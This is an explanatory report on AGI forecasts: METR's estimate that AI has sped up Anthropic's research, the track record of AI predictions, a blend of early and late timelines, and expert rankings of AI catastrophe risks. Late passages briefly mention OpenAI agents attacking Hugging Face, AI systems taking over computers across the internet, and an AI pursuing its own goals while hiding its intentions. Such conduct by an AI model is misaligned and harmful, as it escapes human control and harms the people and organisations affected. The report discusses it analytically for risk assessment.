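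Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers rather than doing research on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR found no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within the METR team, though the group as a whole settled on a doubling.

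Mowshowitz notes that besides its estimate of 1.7 times, Anthropic had published an even lower one, of at least 1.5 times, in its September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5. The three estimates hardly conflict, since METR's range includes them all, but a claim that the company had already doubled its speed depends on a few data points from unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work (ETV Bharat). The study also covers only one company.

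### Does AI research speed itself up?

In spring 2026, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Claude Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute could explain it, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. By November, Todd was extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

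That extension relies on Anthropic's estimates of how its work is divided between people and AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Claude "led" less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work reached at least a lower level, at which AI does large pieces under close human direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. These figures don't show whether AI sped up the work, because they would look much the same if people had handed over tasks that AI does no faster than they did.

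A new type of model can also speed up progress, even if AI did none of the research behind it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines on four measures of capability by testing how well each line predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, the kind that work through a problem at length before answering. But the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, within the period METR used as its baseline, so their arrival alone can't explain why Anthropic sped up again after October 2025.

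A related explanation is that companies got a temporary boost by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A company that raises this stage from 1% of its training compute to 50% multiplies the amount by 50 without buying more chips. It can't repeat that increase, so reinforcement learning can then grow only as fast as total training compute, and progress should slow. METR had figures for the training compute in each area and still ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. That counts against this explanation for the past year, although outsiders can't check the figures.

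Direct measurements of how much AI helps programmers have given conflicting results. METR ran randomised trials in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. Early 2025 models slowed them down, whereas later ones seemed to speed them up. However, METR (2026) now considers the method unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part, or held back the tasks best suited to AI, because they didn't want to work without it. Others now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took. The trials therefore probably understate how much AI helps, by an unknown amount.

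Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the gain in research productivity from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Kwa (2026) concluded that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. In one such model, if coding counts for half of research, output grows with the square root of the amount of code when everything else stays the same, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research. If coding counts for only a third, research output exactly doubles.

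The assumption about quality is doubtful, though. Anthropic itself says in *When AI Builds Itself* that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code. If half the new code is padding, the starting figure is four, and the 2.8 becomes two. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

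Staff surveys give the highest numbers but are the weakest evidence. In May, before its own study, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the company for relying on a staff survey. It found that the survey had too little detail and too small a sample to reveal much about the risk from automated research. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

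The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October and the company's mere doubling in speed could both be right if part of research doesn't speed up at all, for example because experiments take a fixed time, and AI makes everything else 12 times as fast. The fixed part must then have taken about 45% of the original time, so even infinitely fast AI would raise the total speedup from 2 times to just 2.2. If the staff exaggerated and the true gain was threefold, the fixed part is only 25% and the total speedup could still reach four times. This explanation does not favour the early dates, because the closer the true gain is to the survey's figure, the less room is left for further acceleration of this kind.

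The calculation would no longer hold if AI also began to choose better experiments, so that researchers learned more from each hour of computing, or if companies turned to research that needs fewer experiments. The AI Futures Model therefore treats research judgement as a separate stage. McCandlish summarises METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further.

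The date of AGI depends heavily on whether the pace of progress has doubled just once or will keep doubling. Ten years of work at the earlier pace takes five years if the pace stays doubled, but a little over two if it keeps doubling every year. METR's data cover about one year since the acceleration began, and Mowshowitz warns that small differences in how fast an exponential speeds up can change the date dramatically.

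## How much weight the forecasts deserve

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes. But people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many predictions about smaller steps can now be checked.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Thirty-four of the 95 put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of it, which gives little support to the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

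Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) better-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) identified the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both authors agreed. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they thought a column recorded whether an expert had made a prediction, when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil therefore appear in both the expert and non-expert groups.

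The groups did differ when Armstrong sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field instead. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The samples are tiny, but the differences fit the idea that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Sarma and colleagues still quoted the faulty finding in 2026, ten years after the correction.

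The predictions still disagree widely, and there is still good reason to expect them to be poor. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts do best at repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, whereas AGI forecasters may wait decades to find out. They add that people are fairly good at estimating how long a large amount of familiar work will take, but not at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Predicted dates for AGI are therefore more trustworthy if current methods are enough to reach it, but about half the researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll thought they were not.

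In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Researchers evidently respond to what AI can do, rather than always predicting that it is twenty years away. But 18 years is also in the range that forecasters have always favoured, so the latest answer could reflect either careful judgment or habit.

### Test scores and social effects

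In the early 2020s, forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on tests such as MATH reached levels the forecasters had considered very unlikely. Forecasters underestimated progress again in the contest for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). AI researchers also underestimated progress in practical skills. In mid-2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

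Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute reviews the first 38 answers in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to results that AI later achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
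|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Something with a 25% chance should happen one time in four, so the experts' average isn't terrible. All four surprises went in the same direction, but they aren't independent tests, because any general improvement in language models raises all the scores together. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, either. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 32 to 60 times the actual amount.

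The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) was also too cautious in spring 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast of 3 hours and close to the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend. If they had assumed the 89-day doubling time METR measured for the 50% horizon since 2024, they would have forecast about 11 hours.

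Forecasts for 2025 were much better. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people, mostly its X followers and newsletter readers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
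| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

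The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that progress that year ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the best model got 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

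The authors got 65% by giving each category equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but they prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 are about computing power. The scenario fits the rise from automated coding to superintelligence into 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. They graded the predictions in February 2026, months before METR's findings at Anthropic led them to bring their dates forward.

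Forecasters have more often overestimated how fast society would change. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected over three times as much public concern about technology as there turned out to be. Daniel Kokotajlo erred in both directions in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did, and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that had not appeared by spring 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay of the same name that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

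Revenue is the big exception. AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, even though they expected AGI sooner than most people do. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters predict real-world effects less accurately than test scores partly because they have less data to extrapolate. Another likely reason is that test scores depend mainly on the developers, while public concern and propaganda depend on many other people's decisions.

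If these patterns continue, forecasts are more likely to be too late on what AI can do inside a company and too early on social transformation. But the record on tests is only a rough guide to AGI, because AI can do well on a test long before it can do the job the test imitates. RE-Bench, for example, gives a model well-defined problems and quick feedback, which real AI research often lacks.

### Biases and their direction

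Two surveys from around the same time, which defined HLMI in the same way, suggest how much forecasts depend on who answers. The researchers who answered AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, while half of AI Digest's respondents expected it by 2030. Differences in how the surveys asked the question may explain some of the twelve-year gap. But people who volunteer for a long AI forecasting survey are probably unusually interested in AI, and three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. This kind of selection makes the forecast dates earlier. The AI Impacts sample is probably skewed toward later dates, because it includes too few people from the leading companies.

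Question wording can make forecasts earlier or later. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys give later dates when asked for a probability rather than a year, and dates decades later when asked about occupations rather than tasks.

Financial interest mostly pushes company heads toward earlier dates for AGI, though people selling an alternative to today's models gain from later ones. 80,000 Hours considers company leaders too optimistic but also among the most accurate about recent progress, so ignoring them would be a mistake. Some of their claims have already failed. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Prediction markets, where people bet on the answer, don't remove the problem of financial interest. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone with a stake in AI companies could move the price of a long-term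 question that few people trade.

Forecasts that share a source can all be too early or all be too late, and the shared error looks like agreement. METR's time horizon is an input to the AI Futures Model and the subject of a LEAP question, and it probably influences many Metaculus users. If METR's tasks are easier for AI than real work of the same length, all these forecasts will be too early. The misread spreadsheet column shows how long such an error can persist when each writer relies on the last.

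Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling became a target for the chip industry, and he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early AGI date can also attract money and talented people and so bring AGI closer. But if Dario Amodei's warnings persuade governments to slow development, AGI will arrive later than he feared, and his critics may say he was wrong. Forecasters can guard against this by making their date conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, as the AI Futures Project does.

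### Agreement across methods

Surveys, prediction sites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues write that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal". How much it strengthens the signal depends on how independent the methods are.

Suppose five methods each have a typical error of ten years. If the errors are independent, the average of the five has a typical error of 10/√5, or 4.5 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the typical error of the average is

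10 × √(0.6 + 0.4/5) = 8.2 years

If their errors are strongly correlated, five forecasting methods can be worth only about one and a half independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is probably high. The launch of ChatGPT came just before the largest shift in the AI Impacts surveys, and METR's study of Anthropic changed the views of several well-known forecasters within weeks. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. They add that companies' forecasts and investments reinforce each other, so the investments don't independently confirm the forecasts.

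The shift towards earlier dates is still meaningful, because real progress caused it. But it should count as roughly one piece of evidence that many people have seen, rather than several. It is also evidence about the direction of change rather than any particular year. Sarma and colleagues rate the shift "High" for robustness and specific dates "Low". The shift hasn't been steady. Metaculus's medians moved later between February 2025 and June 2026, and the AI Futures Project's did so during 2025.

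In the AI Impacts surveys, most of the shift toward earlier dates came in a single jump between 2022 and 2023, which is not enough to show that forecasters react too slowly. A long series of shifts in one direction would suggest that they do, because someone who has already taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. In that case, readers could reasonably expect the forecasts to move earlier again.

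### Blending an early and a late forecast

People still have to act on some view of the future, so the poor record of forecasts doesn't justify ignoring AGI dates altogether. A government that makes no plans for AGI before 2035 is behaving as if AGI by then were very unlikely, and the record gives it no reason to think so.

It makes more sense to treat the dates as a wide distribution. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that if predictions differ by a century, many of them must be wrong, but the distribution can still be informative. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Even the median did not clearly beat extending the current trend. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) similarly found models superior to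 expert judgement, and recommended greater uncertainty in all kinds of prediction.

Blending two forecasts shows how this works. AI Digest's respondents can serve as the early forecast, if we treat the spread of their dates as one forecaster's probabilities, with 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2040. LEAP's experts can serve as the late forecast. They give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, after allowing for the possibility that it doesn't come this century. If that chance builds up evenly from the start of 2027, it reaches about 6% by the end of 2030. The blended chance of AGI by 2030 is

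P = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 6%

where w is the weight on the early forecast.

| Weight on the early forecast | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 75% | 39% |
| 90% | 46% |

This is only a rough estimate of the chance of something like AGI, because the two groups used different definitions. HLMI is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, so the AI Digest respondents would presumably have given LEAP's AGI more than 50%.

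The weights affect the result much more than the exact value of the late figure, 6%. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. Using either number instead of 6% changes the equal-weight result by less than three percentage points. The averaging method matters somewhat more than the late figure. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, instead of the ordinary average of the probabilities, lowers the result from 28% to 20%.

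Giving the two groups' forecasts equal weight puts the point where the chance of AGI passes 50% in the second half of the 2030s. Neither group's median falls in that period, so the combined median is not a date both would accept.

A reader could start with 50% weight on each forecast and adjust for how well each fits newer evidence. If the evidence is twice as likely when the early forecast is right, the weight on the early forecast rises to two-thirds and the chance of AGI by 2030 rises to about 35%. LEAP's low time-horizon forecast and METR's findings at Anthropic both favour the early forecast. Forecasters' track records don't help much in choosing the weights. AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on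 long-term risks.

It seems defensible to give forecasts of early AGI a weight anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters, which puts the chance of AGI by 2030 between 17% and 39%. That is too high to ignore, but AGI is still more likely to come after 2030.

### The costs of preparing too early and too late

People who want to prepare for early AGI often argue that being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments might regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a country that prepared in the 2020s will still have useful experts and better ways to test AI.

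The exact probability of AGI by 2030 matters more for some measures than others. Suppose a measure is useful only if AGI arrives by then. If the probability is 17%, the measure is worthwhile only if it would prevent harm worth at least about six times its cost. At 39%, about two and a half times is enough. A measure that would prevent harm worth twenty times its cost is therefore worthwhile at either probability, while one that would prevent harm worth four times its cost is worthwhile only at 39%.

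Measures that would be useful even if AGI comes late are easier to justify. If a testing centre returns 70% of its cost when AGI comes late, and there is a 17% chance that AGI comes early, the centre needs to return only about two and a half times its cost in the early case to break even overall. This is why Sarma and colleagues recommend spending on technical expertise and testing whatever the timeline. They also recommend that governments assume the shorter plausible timelines for security, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building test facilities too soon.

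But early preparation can also do harm. Strict rules are easier for large companies to afford than for start-ups, and they could restrict open-source AI or the use of AI for defence. They may also discourage research, and the discoveries lost as a result can't be counted. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any expense if the imagined disaster is large enough. Anyone who uses this argument should therefore say how likely the disaster is and how much the proposed measure would reduce the risk.

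80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding an aeroplane when 30% of experts say it will explode. No sensible passenger would wait for the experts to agree before refusing to board. The comparison shows that disagreement is no reason for inaction, but a passenger can usually take another flight with little inconvenience. Delaying AI could slow medical progress or give a lead to a rival country that doesn't delay, and people disagree about how serious these harms would be.

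Forecasts of early AGI also don't support measures that take a long time to work. A training programme for safety inspectors that takes ten years to produce results won't help if AGI arrives in 2030, however likely that is. The case for such a programme depends on the chance that AGI comes later.

False alarms cost money and make people less likely to trust later warnings. If Paul Christiano is right that there is around a 10% chance of losing control of AI within a year, there is still around a 90% chance that it won't happen that year, and many people will then remember his warning as wrong. Officials who fought for emergency measures because AGI was forecast for 2027 may find it harder to get support in 2032. People will probably still need to take warnings seriously then, because even with three-quarters of the weight on the early forecast, there is a 61% chance that AGI comes after 2030.

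One way to limit the damage is to take cheap, generally useful steps now and make expensive ones depend on what AI can do rather than on a date. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering the later timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They don't want such signs to trigger policies automatically, because people often dispute what the signs mean when they appear. For example, by August 2026 Claude "led" only about a quarter of Anthropic's research but was doing large pieces of the work in more than 90% of it. Whether AI had substantially automated half of that research depends on which figure one uses, and governments would do better to choose a measure before they need the answer.

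## Which dangers experts call most urgent

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., June 2026) compares 24 risks from AI using a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025.

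Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody takes further measures against AI's risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy.

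The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts who rated it | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
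| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Two of these risk categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to cause harm, including through cheap malware, autonomous weapons and engineered diseases, so the study has no separate figure for biological weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, an accident or a system that pursues its own goals. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either category.

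"False information" means falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's mistakes. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines deliberate disinformation as a separate risk, grouped with surveillance and censorship. The 12.8% forecast therefore does not cover propaganda, although a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026) described the risk as the creation and dissemination of "sophisticated false information", which sounds deliberate. Some of the experts may also have mixed inadvertent and deliberate falsehoods. One justified a high rating for false information partly by the cost of scams, which were another of the 24 risks.

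Deliberate disinformation is not among the five most severe risks, but it came third when all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have got 12.5%, about half the share that chose weapons and cyberattacks. Still, almost three-quarters of the experts did not choose weapons and cyberattacks.

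The experts thought that even modest, "pragmatic" measures would help. Assuming such measures, they lowered their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by nine percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and by ten for dangerous capabilities. Risks with high initial estimates also had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and the experts weren't asked which measures would work. The results therefore don't show which measures a government should choose.

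### What the percentages measure

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding those figures gives at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

But the risks are not independent. One disaster could count under several headings, and an AI race could make most of the other risks more likely. If the experts' scenarios overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance, and the answers they collected can't narrow it down further.

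The $100 billion threshold also makes "catastrophe" a much broader category than in ordinary use. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion and killed nobody therefore counts the same as a pandemic that killed a million people, which amounts to $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

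The Delphi threshold of $100 billion may not be high for cybercrime. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, that cybercrime, including online fraud, costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A single attack would have to be extraordinary to reach the threshold, since even high estimates put the cost of WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware attack in 2017, at $10 billion. But if AI raised the total cost of cybercrime by 20%, many small crimes would together add $100 billion in one year.

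The experts were also estimating harm over five years. If losses add up over that time, AI needs to cause only $20 billion of damage a year to reach the catastrophic level, or 4% of the current total. At least some of the panel seem to have understood the question this way, because their comments give $20 billion a year as the threshold. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that.

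Anyone who believes this should give catastrophe a probability close to 100%. If one in ten of the people who rated weapons and cyberattacks gave that answer, the rest would need to average only about 12% to produce the overall 21%. The figure may therefore combine near-certainty about expensive crime with much lower estimates of mass death. Writers who cite it as a 21% chance that AI weapons will kill a million people are misreporting it.

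Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said that people would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation, according to GlobeNewswire. The comparison is looser than it sounds, because an event can be a catastrophe on the study's scale for its cost alone. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident would qualify because it cost Japan well over $100 billion, although its radiation killed very few people.

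Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the figures in July as part of the debate about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the experts had finished answering about eight months before the attack. Their figures are therefore not a reaction to it, and they also predate the faster progress that METR later measured at Anthropic.

### Comparison with other experts

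AI researchers in general rank the dangers differently. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents thought that AI making it easy to spread false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the Delphi percentages count only catastrophic harms. A limited harm that is almost certain can deserve as much concern as a catastrophic one that is unlikely. The Delphi experts' average severity ratings, which count every level of harm, were almost equal, at 3.49 out of 5 for weapons and cyberattacks and 3.44 for false information. But the experts thought weapons and cyberattacks much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The ratings are so close that the order of the top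 five means very little.

Estimates of human extinction cover a rarer event and a longer period. In the same AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 14.4%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%, and superforecasters at about 0.4%.

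Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Their own figure, 21%, is at least 60 times as high. The estimates could still be consistent, because they define catastrophe differently. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill around 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold is one million deaths, and financial losses alone can meet it.

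Part of the difference probably comes from who answered. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Of 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. The other 109 experts came through an open form or professional networks, which may have attracted people who were already worried. But the lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, because superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than experts have.

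The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the same dangers without ranking them by urgency. It divides AI's risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the manipulation of opinion come under malicious use. The report is good evidence that specialists from many countries take all three seriously.

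Few of these respondents had to know much about the fields in which the harm would occur. To join the Delphi panel, a person needed two years of relevant work on AI or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some panellists work in computer security, but Saeri and colleagues don't report how many, and their list of specialities has no separate entry for biology. The AI Impacts respondents qualified by publishing AI research.

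The size of the danger depends on facts that AI specialists may not know. A virologist has a better idea of which laboratory steps beginners fail at, and a security practitioner knows how long hospitals take to fix a known flaw. These experts might be more worried than AI specialists, or less worried. Without their views, the estimates are less certain but not necessarily too high.

### Whether the dangers depend on AGI

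The Delphi study's definitions don't require AGI, and its five-year period ends long before most LEAP experts expect AGI. Those experts give AGI roughly a 6% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If the Delphi panel agreed, then even if AGI were certain to cause a catastrophe through weapons or cyberattacks, it could account for only about 6 of the 21 percentage points. Less general systems would have to account for the other 15 or so.

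That calculation depends on LEAP's dates. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 28% chance, the result of weighting an early and a late forecast equally, could attribute the entire 21% to AGI. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel for AGI dates, but the comments they published on weapons and cyberattacks mostly describe AI narrower than AGI, such as tools that criminals can buy to write malicious code and find weak points in software.

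All three dangers could grow without AGI:

- Lukosiute and colleagues point out that cybercrime could rise by 20% if criminals simply became more efficient at what they already do, with no new kind of AI ability.
- An AI system that corrected a novice's mistakes in a biology laboratory could be dangerous even if it were useless as an accountant.
- Propaganda needs convincing text, pictures and a way to reach people. It doesn't need a system that can do every office job.

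AI could therefore cause harm early even if AGI arrives late. If AGI arrives early, good safeguards could still prevent early harm by keeping even a system that meets a demanding definition of AGI from helping criminals.

AGI could still make the dangers much greater, because an attack usually has several steps and fails if any one of them does. If an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each step of a five-step plan, the plan has about a 3% chance of success. A narrow AI system that raises the chance for one step to 90% would bring the plan's chance to just under 6%, while a general system that does so for all five steps would bring it to 59%.

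This helps explain why people who agree that AI already helps attackers can disagree about how much that matters. Those who expect the remaining steps to stay difficult for AI will expect modest harm until AI is far more general. But the steps are not equally hard, so a narrow system that removed the hardest one could make a large difference on its own. If the hardest step had a 5% chance of success and each of the others had 90%, removing the hardest step would raise the plan's chance of success from about 3% to 59%.

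The risk of losing control of AI depends more on general ability than the risk of misuse does. A system that pursues its own goals against human opposition has to plan, hide its intentions and deal with unexpected obstacles, with no human accomplice to make up for its weaknesses. But it might not need to be good at everything. Dario Amodei's warning about agents taking over computers across the internet, for instance, mostly concerns hacking and coordination.

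### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think forecasts of AI's abilities are much less useful for predicting harm than people assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform society, as electricity and the internet did. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because people in those fields want evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it.

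They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. An AI system that could run a power station does no damage there if the operators never connect it to the controls. On this view, society has many chances to limit harm after a capability appears, so the arrival of AGI is not a deadline for doing so.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on defences outside the AI system to prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests will always fulfil some of them. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the message whoever wrote it. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather make society more resilient than restrict who can have powerful AI, because they think restrictions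 would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards.

Some evidence fits their view. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* includes a 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe of whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Better hacking tools alone may not be enough to cause disruption on that scale. Lukosiute and colleagues also think AI could reduce the damage from cybercrime if it helps defenders more than attackers.

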